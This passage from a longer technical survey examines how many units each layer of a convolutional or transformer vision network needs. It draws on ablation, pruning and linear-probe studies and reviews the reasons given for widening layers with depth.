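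The fall in intrinsic dimension before the tunnel is harder to interpret because it seems to contradict the counts of labelled concepts. In VGG-16, Bau and colleagues matched more distinct concepts in the last convolutional layer than in any earlier one, while Ansuini and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension falls through most of the network. Both results can hold if late layers have many features but each, unlike edges, is absent from most photographs. A layer could then learn more features than the one before it and still have a lower intrinsic dimension, because fewer of them vary from one picture of a dog to the next.

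## How many units each layer needs: ablation, pruning and probes

A layer can contain features that contribute little to classification. To find out how much of a layer the network needs, researchers remove units and measure what the network can no longer do. The result depends on which classes the network must still recognise, how much accuracy it is allowed to lose, and whether the remaining weights are retrained.

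Single-unit ablation sets one unit's activation to zero for every image. Group ablation does this to several units at once, which can reveal units that compensate for one another. Pruning permanently removes units or individual weights, usually to make a network smaller or faster. Without retraining, the drop in accuracy shows how heavily the network relied on the removed parts. Retraining lets the remaining weights replace some of the lost function, so it shows how small the network can become and still do the task.

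### Twenty units for one class

Bau and colleagues tested conv5_3, the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained VGG-16 whose units they had matched to labelled concepts. For each of the 365 kinds of scene, they removed each of the 512 units in turn and measured how much worse the network became at telling that scene from the rest. They then removed groups of units without retraining, starting with either the most or the least important. They ranked the units using training images and measured the accuracies below on new ones.

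| Units left in conv5_3 | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| (Guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

The top four units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Results were similar for other scenes. On average, removing a scene's top 20 units cut accuracy on that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

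Although each class needs few units, the whole task needs many. Classes must share units, because 20 for each of 365 scenes would make 7,300 and the layer has only 512. The average unit is therefore among the top 20 for about 14 scenes. Trees and snow, for example, help to identify many kinds of place. Bau and colleagues found that the units important to the most classes also matched labelled concepts best.

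The 77.7% somewhat overstates how well the 20 units recognize ski resorts. It comes from a two-way test against a mixture of all the other scenes, and a network that does well on this test may still confuse ski resorts with other snowy places.

### What one unit is worth

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed single units from AlexNet and ResNet18. In the scene-trained AlexNet, no single removal in the three convolutional layers they plotted lowered overall accuracy by as much as one percentage point. Removing a conv5 unit that responds to beds, for example, lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on bedrooms by 15 points and on youth hostels by 23.

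Removing almost any single unit from conv5 had little effect on overall accuracy, but for more than half of the units it lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest loss was 50 points, which lowers the average over all 365 classes by only 0.14 points.

For each class, Zhou and colleagues also removed conv5 units one after another, always choosing the unit whose removal would most reduce accuracy on that class. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of units at random made a negligible difference.

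### Why ablation gives no fixed count

Suppose two units each have an activation of 1 when an image contains snow and 0 otherwise. A later unit adds their activations and becomes active if the total exceeds 0.5. Removing either unit changes nothing, because the other still brings the total to 1 when there is snow. Neither unit therefore appears necessary when they are ablated one at a time, even though the network can't detect snow with both removed.

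If the threshold is raised to 1.5, removing either unit silences the later unit, so single-unit ablation finds two necessary units. A little retraining could lower the threshold back to 0.5, and one unit would then be enough. The layer has one snow feature throughout, but the number of units counted as necessary for it is zero, one or two.

Training can also move this kind of redundancy from one layer to another. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with dropout in conv5, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Removing a conv5 unit then did much less damage to the worst-affected class than it did without dropout, but removing a conv4 unit did more. An ablation count for conv4 can therefore depend on how conv5 was trained.

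Residual connections provide another kind of backup, since they carry a layer's input around it. *Efficient Inference of CNNs via Channel Pruning* (2019) compares VGG-16 with ResNet-50 and finds that ResNet-50 tolerates the loss of channels much better. In one of its early blocks, accuracy stayed fairly high even after a layer lost almost all its input channels. Taken literally, this result would mean that the layer needs almost no inputs. Removing the same share of input channels from a layer in the last group of blocks reduced accuracy to zero.

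### Pruning VGG-16 at each depth

In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) ranked the units in each layer by the sum of their absolute weights and removed those with the smallest sums. Removing a unit also removes its feature map and the weights in the next layer that apply to that map.

Li and colleagues pruned a VGG-16 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, one layer at a time. Each of the six layers with 512 units could lose at least 60% of them without affecting accuracy. With retraining, each could lose almost 90%, leaving about 50 units. The first layer also tolerated pruning well, but the next few did not. Li and colleagues point out that after losing 80% of its units, the first layer still has 12 to represent three colour channels, whereas the same cut in the second layer leaves 12 units to represent 64 channels.

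These limits apply to one layer at a time, so they can't be added together to get a limit for the whole network. When the researchers pruned several layers together, they removed only half the units in the wide layers. After retraining, the error was 6.60%, compared with 6.75% before pruning.

Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, removed individual weights from a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, alternating between pruning and retraining. The network kept 7.5% of its weights with no loss of accuracy. The table compares these ImageNet results with those for the CIFAR-10 network that Li and colleagues pruned in several layers at once.

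| Block of VGG-16 | Weights kept in each layer, ImageNet | Units kept in each layer, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58%, 22% | 32 of 64, 64 of 64 |
| 2 | 34%, 36% | 128 of 128 |
| 3 | 53%, 24%, 42% | 256 of 256 |
| 4 | 32%, 27%, 34% | 256 of 512 |
| 5 | 35%, 29%, 36% | 256 of 512 |
| Fully connected | 4%, 4%, 23% | All |

The share of weights kept on ImageNet shows no clear trend with depth across the convolutional layers. Pruning removes the most weights from the first two fully connected layers, which hold most of the network's weights. The percentages also depend partly on how Han and colleagues chose each layer's threshold, which they set after testing the layer's sensitivity to pruning. A layer can lose two-thirds of its weights without losing any units, as long as every unit keeps some of its connections.

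Such figures depend heavily on retraining. Han and colleagues could remove about half of AlexNet's weights without losing accuracy when they did not retrain the network, and eight-ninths when they retrained it repeatedly.

### Ten classes or a thousand

Pruning units on ImageNet gave almost the opposite result to CIFAR-10. He, Zhang and Sun (2017), in *Channel Pruning for Accelerating Very Deep Neural Networks*, kept the channels from which a linear map could best reconstruct the next layer's output. In VGG-16, this became gradually harder from the early layers to the late ones. They pruned the first three blocks hardest, pruned the fourth more gently, and left the fifth alone because it took little computing time and its units were "not redundant". After retraining, the network ran twice as fast with no loss of accuracy, and four times as fast with one point more error. (That error counts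 an image as wrong only if the right class isn't among the network's top five guesses.)

VGG-16 could do without at least half the units in its last block on CIFAR-10, but apparently few of them on ImageNet. The two datasets differ in number of classes and in image size. The last maps are 14 × 14 on ImageNet but 2 × 2 on CIFAR-10, and Li and colleagues suspected that filters are of little use on maps that small.

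An experiment in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) helps to separate these explanations. It tested how well a linear map could reconstruct a convolutional layer's input patches from its output. The networks were trained on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes instead of ten. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the map recovered 98% of the variance with ten classes and 75% with 100. For ResNet18, the figures were 93% and 49%.

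Layers with random weights showed almost the same gap when they received the same inputs, so the gap seems to come from the late layers' inputs. With ten classes, the incoming activations probably vary in fewer directions, which leaves more of the 512 units with nothing distinct to represent. The match with the pruning results suggests a connection, but Spiridonov and colleagues did not prune any networks.

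Their ImageNet results fit as well. In seven of nine networks, including VGG-16, the recoverable share fell from nearly 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last of the layers with filters larger than 1 × 1. The best predictor was the number of directions that cover 98% of the input's variance, divided by the layer's width. Late layers in these networks receive more variation than they have units to pass on, so it is not surprising that removing units there does damage. (A more powerful decoder than a linear map would recover more, so the percentages are lower limits.)

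### Other networks and other goals

The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 don't behave like VGG-16. Li and colleagues found that the deeper layers of ResNet-56 were more sensitive to pruning. They removed 60% of the units from the layers they pruned in the first stage, 30% in the second and 10% in the third, and the error hardly changed (6.96% before pruning, 6.94% after pruning and retraining). This network has 0.85 million weights, compared with 15 million in their VGG-16, so its late layers have fewer spare units. For ResNet-34 on ImageNet, they removed 50%, 60% and 40% in the first three stages, and the error rose by about one percentage point. In both networks they pruned only the first layer of each block and skipped the most sensitive blocks, which tend to be where the width changes.

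*Exploring Vision Neural Network Pruning via Screening Methodology* (2025) reports that a layer's width affects how much of it survives pruning. In its ResNet-56, wide layers kept only a small fraction of their channels, while narrow layers kept most of theirs. In DenseNet-40, which adds the same small number of channels at every layer, pruning removed channels much more evenly across layers.

Recent pruning methods differ in which layers they cut most. *CoSeP* (2025) finds more redundancy in deeper convolutional layers and removes more there. *MDP* (2025) removes most from the early layers of ResNet50, but its target was an 85% cut in running time, and early layers are slow because their feature maps are large. *Structured Channel Network Pruning with Bi-Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2026) compresses the earlier layers of VGG-16 and keeps the last one at full width for the classifier. In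 ResNets, it keeps the width of each block's output unchanged, because the residual connection has to add that output to the block's input. The number of units left in each layer therefore depends partly on what the pruning was meant to save and which widths the architecture allowed it to change.

Retraining after pruning can change which layers look necessary. According to *Building Efficient ConvNets using Redundant Feature Pruning* (2018), removing near-duplicate filters from a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 did the most harm in layers 1, 3, 4, 9, 11 and 12. Retraining could make up for the loss in layers 9, 11 and 12, but less well in layers 1, 3 and 4.

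A network may need to be larger during training than it is after pruning. When Li and colleagues trained the pruned version of ResNet-56 from random weights, its error was 8.69%, compared with 6.94% when they started from the weights left after pruning. For VGG-16 the difference was much smaller, 6.88% compared with 6.60%.

### Wider networks come to depend on more weights

If a task needed a fixed number of weights, a larger network should lose a larger share of its weights before accuracy fell. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* by training the same designs at 0.1 to 5 times their usual width. They then removed the smallest 2% of weights in each layer, tested the network, and repeated this without retraining until accuracy had dropped by 5%. The share of weights left at that point is the network's effective density.

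| Width | Fully connected, MNIST | Expected if the number of weights were fixed | Small ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Expected if the number of weights were fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1× | 70.6% | 100% | 55.0% | 100% |
| 0.5× | 50.7% | 91.0% | 53.1% | 98.6% |
| 1× | 43.3% | 43.3% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| 2× | 39.0% | 19.5% | 54.4% | 26.4% |
| 5× | 32.2% | 6.0% | – | – |

In the ResNet, the density barely changed, so the number of weights the network depended on grew in step with its size. The fully connected network became sparser as it widened, but not nearly fast enough to keep the number constant. It depended on about 17,000 weights at the smallest width and about 620,000 at the largest, about 37 times as many, although training stopped at the same loss. Both networks classified the same digits, so the number of weights a trained network depends on is a poor measure of how many its task requires.

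Schoots and colleagues considered three explanations. One is that weights that start small may stay small, which would fix the density before training. They found some support for this in convolutional networks, but in the hidden layers of the wider fully connected networks, weights that were small before training were less likely than chance to be small afterwards. Another is that wide networks might learn different functions from narrow ones. The widest fully connected networks did resemble one another in which images they classified correctly, but the convolutional networks showed no clear pattern by width.

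The remaining explanation is that a wider network separates its features more and has fewer polysemantic units. If so, the extra weights would reflect extra or cleaner features. Earlier work indirectly supports this, since doubling a layer's width made units more selective for single classes under some training methods, but Schoots and colleagues did not test it. Their pruning rule is also crude because some small weights matter, so a better search could find smaller networks that still work.

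### What linear probes can read

A linear probe tests what a layer contains without removing anything. Alain and Bengio gave each layer its own linear classifier, which turns the activations *h* into class probabilities:

p = softmax(W·h + b)

Training adjusts only the probe's weights *W* and biases *b*. No layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, so a lower error at a later layer means the class has become easier for the probe to read.

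For an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, each probe received one number per channel.

| Part of ResNet-50 | Channels | Error after the first block | Error after the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 99% | – |
| Stage 1 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| Stage 2 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| Stage 3 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| Stage 4 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

Most of the improvement in probe error must come from what the layers compute, although later probes also receive more input values, which could by itself lower the error. The error fell by 26 points within stage 3, where the number of channels stays the same, and did not fall between stages 2 and 3, where the number of channels doubled.

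On MNIST, the probes' error also fell at almost every step of a trained convolutional network. Even in the untrained network, it fell from 8% to 2%, mostly at the first ReLU. Random filters followed by a non-linear function already make digits easier to separate, so low probe error doesn't prove that a layer has learned anything.

Probes can also reveal layers that contribute nothing. Alain and Bengio built a digit classifier with 128 layers of 128 units and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes found no useful signal in the bypassed layers, which contained thousands of units.

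Probes can also predict properties other than the class. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) used them on a vision transformer trained only to classify images, to predict whether each patch contained an object boundary and how far the patch was from the camera. The boundary score (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.46 at the input to 0.82 after three layers, peaked at 0.83 after five, and fell to 0.62 after the twelfth and last. An untrained network scored about 0.60 from the third layer on. The average distance error was still 1.08 metres after three layers, fell to 0.88 after five, and rose to 0.99 after the last.

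Sanghavi found that distance was most readable after layer eight, three layers after the peak for boundaries. But the distance errors after layers five and eight are the same to the nearest millimetre, so the positions of the peaks are weak evidence that boundaries become readable before distance. The early layers provide stronger evidence, because after three layers boundaries were almost as readable as they would ever be, while distance had hardly improved.

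### Readable but unused

Suppose a layer has one unit for fur and another for background brightness, and every later unit gives the brightness unit a weight of zero. A probe can recover the brightness perfectly, but removing that unit doesn't change the network's outputs. Conversely, a linear probe may miss a property that later layers extract with non-linear functions.

To learn more about how the transformer uses distance, Sanghavi removed a single direction from the activations, the one the distance probe uses. The probe's error rose by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer. This shows that the probe relies on that direction but, as Sanghavi acknowledges, not that the classifier does. Testing that would require removing the direction and checking whether the predicted classes change.

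### Simple and complex features in ResNet50

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, combined probes with a measure of use. They extracted 10,000 features from the last hidden layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet50 with a learned dictionary about five times as large as the layer's width. (They chose that size, so the 10,000 is not an estimate of how many features the layer has.) They then used linear probes to test how well each feature could be read from earlier layers:

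complexity = 1 − average over layers of the information a linear probe can extract

Features have low complexity if they are readable from the start and high complexity if they become readable only near the end. Simple features included colours (such as those of grass and sky), lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Many features related to people had medium complexity. Ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex.

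The result for curves is surprising because InceptionV1 has curve detectors in its early layers. But the probe has to predict how strongly one particular late feature responds, and a late "curve" feature may depend on much more than a curved edge.

Fel and colleagues compared the 100 simplest features with the 100 most complex. After about the third block, the residual path already carried nearly all the information about the simple features, and later blocks changed them little. The complex features formed gradually across the blocks. A late layer's units can therefore include simple features that an early layer computed, so it is misleading to assume that every feature found at one depth was computed there.

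Fel and colleagues could also calculate how much each feature contributed to the class scores, because the final step from features to scores is linear. In the trained network, complex features tended to contribute less, a tendency that was absent after the first of 90 passes through the training data. During training, the most important 1% of features became readable at earlier layers, even though the average complexity of all the features rose at first and then levelled off. These features all come from the last hidden layer, so the measurements exclude any that the network used in earlier layers and then discarded.

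## Whether layer width should follow the feature count

Most convolutional classifiers get wider with depth. Designers settled on this pattern before anyone had counted features layer by layer, and they justified it more by lost resolution and computing time than by a need for more features in late layers. Later experiments moved units between layers or set widths from measurements, and their results conflict on where a network needs its units.

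### The original reasons for widening

LeNet-5, an early digit classifier, has 6 feature maps in its first convolutional layer, 16 in its second and 120 in its third. Its designers called this arrangement a "bipyramid" because the number of maps grows as the maps shrink. Smaller maps lose detail about position, and the designers wanted a richer set of features to make up for the loss. The compensation was only partial, since the total number of values falls from 4,704 in the first layer (28 × 28 positions per map) to 1,600 in the second (10 × 10) and 120 in the third (one position). This reasoning supports having more features in later layers, but it can't be used to calculate how many.

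Simonyan and Zisserman doubled VGG's width after each pooling layer until it reached 512. Their only stated reason was that they had followed the design principles of earlier networks. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018) gives two other reasons. Doubling keeps the amount of computation per layer about the same, and a larger receptive field contains more variation, which takes more filters to represent. Only the second reason ties width to features. But a classifier can ignore most of that variation, so the number of useful filters doesn't necessarily have to grow.

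Szegedy, Liu and colleagues came closer to deriving width from features when they designed GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. They started from a theoretical result about building a network one layer at a time, by grouping units whose activations rise and fall together and making each group one unit of the next layer. Each layer would then have as many units as the previous layer had groups. They used this procedure only as inspiration and never ran it to set GoogLeNet's widths, which rise from 64 to 1,024. They called the project highly speculative and designed most of their networks to use at most 1.5 billion multiplications and additions per image. They also cautioned that the network's success might not be due to the principles behind it, and reported that the exact sizes made relatively little difference.

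By 2016 the custom had become a rule of thumb. Smith and Topin (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Design Patterns*, drew 14 recommendations from the literature. "Pyramid Shape" is to shrink the feature maps and add channels smoothly from input to output. "Available Resources Guide Layer Widths" is to choose the first layer's width according to the available memory and computing power and the required accuracy. They tested new architectures in their experiments but did not test these two rules.

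### Equal computation in every layer

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which introduced ResNet, gives the clearest statement of the argument for setting layer width by computing time. Layers with feature maps of the same size have the same number of filters, and the number of filters doubles whenever the height and width of the maps halve, so that each layer takes the same time to compute.

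The number of multiplications in a convolutional layer is

positions × filter area × input units × output units

A layer with 3 × 3 filters, 64 units, 64 input channels and maps of 56 × 56 needs 56 × 56 × 9 × 64 × 64 = 115,605,504 multiplications. A layer with 128 units, 128 input channels and maps of 28 × 28 needs the same number, 28 × 28 × 9 × 128 × 128. The totals match because halving the height and width of the maps leaves a quarter of the positions, while doubling the number of units and input channels multiplies the connections at each position by four.

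| Map size | Width | Multiplications per layer | Weights per layer | Values per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 | 64 | 115,605,504 | 36,864 | 200,704 |
| 28 × 28 | 128 | 115,605,504 | 147,456 | 100,352 |
| 14 × 14 | 256 | 115,605,504 | 589,824 | 50,176 |
| 7 × 7 | 512 | 115,605,504 | 2,359,296 | 25,088 |

(The first layer after each change costs half as much, because its input still has the old width.)

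This calculation doesn't take features into account, so the widths would be the same for a network that classified digits, or for one in which half the late units detected the same thing. Although the computation per layer stays constant, the number of weights per layer rises 64-fold from the top of the table to the bottom, and the number of values falls by a factor of eight. VGG follows the rule through its first four blocks, but its last block has 512 units instead of the 1,024 the rule would give, so a layer there needs a quarter as much computation as one in the block before.

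A designer has a good reason to widen late layers even when the features at every depth are equally useful, because late units take less computation. Adding one unit to a layer in the top row of the table takes another 56 × 56 × 9 × 64 multiplications, or about 1.8 million. Adding one in the bottom row takes about 226,000, an eighth as many, so a fixed amount of computation allows far more units in late layers.

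*Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost* (2014) gives an example of trading spatial resolution for width. Adding a pooling layer with a stride of three cut the number of positions in the layers after it to a ninth, which made room for a layer of 2,304 filters without changing the computing time. Accuracy improved, and the paper credits the additional filters. It also notes that coarser maps let each filter cover more of the image, so the gain may not be due to width alone.

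The widening in ResNet is therefore poor evidence that late layers have more to represent. The arithmetic also doesn't show that dividing a fixed amount of computation equally among layers is best, which has to be established by experiments.

### Moving filters to the early layers

Mundt, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Layer-wise Feature Amounts in Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, tested the custom directly. They took a 16-layer VGG and moved its filters between layers while keeping the total nearly constant. The share for each layer came from a skew normal curve, a bell curve that can lean to one side:

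1. Choose the layer where the curve peaks (1 to 16), how broad it is (0.5 to 5.5) and how strongly it leans to either side (−40 to 40).
2. Divide the area under the curve into slices, one per layer.
3. Scale the slices so that together they equal the number of filters in the original network.
4. Drop any design whose total falls more than 5% short.

The grid contained 3,696 combinations, of which 203 remained. Mundt and colleagues trained these networks on each of three datasets: MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. On all three, accuracy tended to be higher when the peak was nearer the input, most clearly on CIFAR-10, where accuracy varied most. Broad curves also did better than narrow ones. Experiments with ten-layer networks showed the same trends.

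There are good reasons to make early layers wide. Later layers can't recover information that an early layer has discarded, so a narrow early layer limits the whole network. Mundt and colleagues suggest such a bottleneck as a possible explanation. Early features also come in many rotated versions, such as InceptionV1's curve detectors, and a layer with too few units would have to omit or merge some of the angles.

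The experiment is weaker evidence for a peak near the input than it appears. A curve that peaks late leaves few filters for the first layers, and some of the narrow curves gave a layer only two. The late-peaking networks may have failed because their early layers had too few filters, in which case early layers need some minimum width but not the largest share.

Moving filters between layers also changed the number of parameters, because the number of weights in a filter depends on the width of the layer before it. Most of the networks had similar totals, but those with many filters in the last two fully connected layers had fewer parameters, which could account for part of their lower accuracy.

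Computation varied far more. On images of 32 × 32 pixels, VGG's first layers work at 1,024 positions and its last convolutional layers at four. A layer with 512 units and 512 inputs takes 2.4 billion multiplications at 1,024 positions and 9.4 million at four. Networks with wide early layers could therefore use much more computation with the same number of filters. A designer usually can't move width between layers without changing the depth, the number of filters, the number of parameters or the amount of computation.

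Small images also put late layers at a disadvantage. Judging by the pruning experiments, removing units from late layers may reduce accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10 but a lot on ImageNet. Mundt and colleagues say that answering the question requires larger datasets.

They used training settings chosen for ordinary VGG networks, without tuning them for the unusual shapes. Better settings might have widened the lead of the early-heavy networks.

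### Feature maps or parameters

Widening a layer adds both units and weights, and either could cause a gain in accuracy. *Understanding Deep Architectures using a Recursive Convolutional Network* (Eigen, Rolfe and colleagues, 2013) separated the two by reusing weights. All the convolutional layers in its networks had the same width, *M*. Each layer had its own filters in the "untied" version, while in the "tied" version every layer after the first used the same set of filters, so extra layers added no parameters.

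For a network with *L* layers after the first, the number of parameters in the untied version is

P = 192M + 9M²L + M(L + 1) + 640M + 10

The formula's terms cover the first layer's filters, the later filters, the biases and the final classifier. The tied version uses *L* = 1, however many layers the network has. An untied network with three later layers and 71 feature maps has 195,473 parameters, while a tied one with the same number of layers and 108 feature maps has 195,058. The tied network is about 50% wider but has only 0.2% fewer parameters.

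Eigen and colleagues compared many such pairs on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, with two to eight later layers and between 16 and 256 maps. The wider network in each pair did about as well as the narrower one. When they held width and depth constant, untied networks, which have more parameters, did better than tied ones. Adding layers also tended to help, even when it added no parameters. They concluded that the number of feature maps matters mostly because more maps add more weights.

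If this holds generally, designers should think about parameters and depth instead of matching width to a feature count. But the tied network, though it has more maps, must use the same filters at every depth, so it can't have one set for edges and another for objects. The extra width could have helped while the shared filters hurt, with the two effects roughly cancelling. Eigen and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour of tied networks was still largely unknown, and that they had tested only a simplified design with one pooling layer. All their layers were also equally wide, so the experiment can't show which depth benefits most from extra units.

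### Growing a network one unit at a time

Another approach is to let training decide the widths. In earlier work, Mundt, Konda and colleagues (2017), in *Building effective deep neural network architectures one feature at a time*, started with one unit in each layer and added more as follows:

1. Train the network, and after each update compare every unit's weights with their random starting values.
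2. If all the units in a layer have changed from their starting pattern, add one unit to that layer.
3. Whenever any layer has grown, reset all the weights and start training again.
4. Stop adding units once every layer contains at least one that training leaves as it was.

The idea is that a network does not need its unchanged units. In a test of this, removing the unchanged units from an oversized digit classifier did not reduce its accuracy. When the same network was trained on CIFAR-100, every unit changed, and removing any of them hurt performance.

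The grown networks were widest in the middle and narrower towards both ends, whether they were shallow, VGG or residual networks. Repeated runs gave similar shapes. Harder datasets produced larger networks. An 11-layer VGG normally has 13.7 million parameters, while the grown versions had 3.4 million for MNIST, 7.5 million for CIFAR-10 and 10.8 million for CIFAR-100. All three made slightly fewer errors than the original, so extra parameters can't explain their advantage.

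Mundt and colleagues suggest that a network first spreads the images out in a high-dimensional space, where they are easier to separate, and then gathers them into classes. Estimates of intrinsic dimension also rise and then fall, though they measure something else, and the early rise may be an artefact. The widths produced by the growth rule can overstate the number of features, because two units can both move away from their starting weights and end up detecting the same thing. The number of units also depended on how the researchers drew the starting weights. With one common method, networks seemed to need more units to reach the same accuracy.

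### Widths from principal components

Principal component analysis counts two units that always respond together as only one direction. Garg, Panda and Roy (2018), in *A Low Effort Approach to Structured CNN Design Using PCA*, used it to redesign trained networks. They recorded each convolutional layer's activations before the ReLU, treating every image position as a separate sample, and found how many directions covered 99.9% of the variance. They set the layer's new width to that number, then trained the narrower network from random weights.

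| Network and data | Original widths | New widths, first layer to last | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 64 to 512 | 11, 42, 103, 118, 238, 249, 249, 424, 271, 160, 36, 38, 42 | 94.07%, 93.76% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 64 to 512 | 11, 45, 97, 114, 231, 241, 245, 242, 473, 388, 146, 92, 31, 39, 42, 212 | 72.09%, 71.59% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 64 to 512 | 6, 30, 49, 100, 169, 189, 205, 210, 400, 455, 480, 490, 492, 492, 492, 492 | 74.24%, 74.00% |

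On the small photographs, the widths rise to a peak in the middle layers and then fall sharply, while on ImageNet they rise and level off. The ImageNet result is the best support in these studies for widening with depth on a demanding task. The share of the available width that the network used also rose, from 9% in the first layer to 82% by the end of the third block and 96% in the last four layers, so the pattern isn't simply a copy of the original design.

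However, the architecture limits the ImageNet counts at both ends of the network. A first-layer filter takes 3 × 3 pixels in three colours as input, or 27 numbers. Before the ReLU, each unit is a weighted sum of these numbers, so the layer's activations can't vary in more than 27 directions, no matter how many units it has. At the other end, the count can't exceed the original width of 512. Finding 492 directions in a layer of 512 units suggests that the layer is nearly full, but doesn't show how wide it would need to be to have unused directions.

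Garg and colleagues interpreted the collapse on small photographs as a sign that the network had too many layers. They removed every layer that didn't add directions and retrained the rest. The CIFAR-100 network went from 16 convolutional layers to seven, each wider than the one before (11, 45, 97, 114, 231, 245 and 473), and its accuracy rose to 73.03%. On this interpretation, the peak in the middle appears because the network is deeper than its task requires, so the same measurements could support either a bulge in width or a steady rise.

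The variance threshold is also a choice. Keeping a smaller share of the variance gave narrower networks with lower accuracy, which fell roughly linearly at first. The method doesn't work for ResNets, because their residual connections can bring back directions that an earlier layer has dropped. It also counts directions rather than features, and a layer can have far more features than directions.

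### Rising widths found by search

Researchers can also train hundreds of networks with different widths and look at the best. In *Rethinking Channel Dimensions for Efficient Model Design*, Han, Yun and colleagues (2020) began by calculating the rank of a layer's output (the number of independent directions in it) in random networks and dividing it by the layer's width. A non-linear function can raise the rank above the width of the layer's input, but only by a limited amount. When a layer was many times wider than its input, the rank of its output fell well short of its width, so some of the added units were redundant. This is an argument for widening layers gradually, whatever the features are.

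Han and colleagues then searched for good widths under four sets of limits on parameters and computation, training 200 small networks on CIFAR-100 for each. In the best networks, width increased almost linearly with depth. With five blocks, the best network had widths of 34, 34, 45, 55 and 66 and reached 63.4% accuracy, while the worst had widths of 36, 36, 36, 36 and 83 and reached 61.1%. With nine blocks and a limit of about 100 million operations, the best widths were 24, 33, 42, 50, 59, 68, 77, 85 and 94. They used the same linear pattern to redesign an existing lightweight network as ReXNet, which scored 77.9% on ImageNet, compared with 77.3% for EfficientNet-B0, which uses about the same amount of computation.

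The search could not have found that early layers should be widest, because it only allowed widths that stayed level or increased with depth. Han and colleagues excluded decreasing widths because they take too much computation. They also found that width increased more steeply for CIFAR-10 than for CIFAR-100, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that widening reflects the number of features, since CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. They attribute the difference to the limit on parameters, because the final classifier for 100 classes uses more of them and leaves fewer for the other layers.

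The RegNet family of networks came from a search that began with fewer restrictions. According to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook that describes the procedure, the researchers compared whole populations of networks, adding one rule at a time to see whether the distribution of errors improved. Forcing all stages to share certain internal ratios made no difference. Requiring each stage to be at least as wide as the one before did improve results. Among the best networks, width followed

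width of block *j* ≈ c₀ + c₁ · *j*

with a positive slope c₁. The original paper, *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020), rounds this line into steps, so that several blocks in a row share a width, and finds that the best individual networks fit the steps well.

RegNet is better evidence for widening than ReXNet because its starting population included networks that narrowed with depth, and these did worse. It conflicts with the 2018 VGG experiment less than it appears to, because that experiment held the number of filters constant, while RegNet compared networks with similar amounts of computation, and each early unit takes a lot of computation. Even if an extra early unit helps more than an extra late one, eight late units could still help more than one early unit.

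### When training uses no labels

A stronger case for tying width to features comes from networks whose layers learn without any signal from the output. *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (2022) trains each convolutional layer only on the activity passing through it. The first layer has 96 units, and each later layer multiplies the width by a fixed factor. A factor of 4 keeps the number of values per layer constant, because each pooling layer leaves a quarter of the positions. Adding layers improved performance only if the network also became wider.

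This makes sense if there are more patterns to represent in late layers. Without labels, there is no way to determine which combinations matter for the classes, so a layer has to represent a broad selection of them. Training with labels can discard the combinations that don't matter, which would explain why a doubling or less is enough for networks trained that way. But the growth soon becomes impractical, since with a factor of 4, a fifth layer would have 24,576 units.

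### Layers of constant width

Standard vision transformers don't widen with depth. The four that Dorszewski and colleagues studied in 2025 have 768 units in each of 12 layers. Within each layer, a separate step usually expands the activations to four times that width and then reduces them again, but the expansion is the same at every depth.

The ResNet arithmetic leads to constant width in a vision transformer. A transformer that divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 16 × 16 pixel patches has 14 × 14 patches, and it keeps all of them from the first layer to the last. Since the number of positions stays the same, equal computation per layer means equal width. Residual connections are a second reason for constant width, because they can only add lists of the same length. Whenever the width of a ResNet changes, He and colleagues have to fill the shorter list with zeros or add an extra linear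 map.

Convolutional networks with stages remain in use alongside transformers. One example is ConvNeXt, which Cammarata compared with InceptionV1 in 2026. Its ConvNeXt-T version has widths of 96, 192, 384 and 768, while its feature maps shrink from 56 × 56 to 7 × 7. This is ResNet's schedule with larger widths. Pruning methods from 2025, such as MDP and CoSeP, change layer widths after training, but they differ in which layers they cut most. The 2024 review *On filter design in deep convolutional neural network* reports that researchers still believe the best number of filters depends on the data.

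A network can represent a growing variety of concepts without growing wider. In the transformers, the number of distinct labels that Dorszewski and colleagues matched to units roughly doubled with depth. Units don't have to represent several concepts each for this to happen, because more units in the early layers had the same label.

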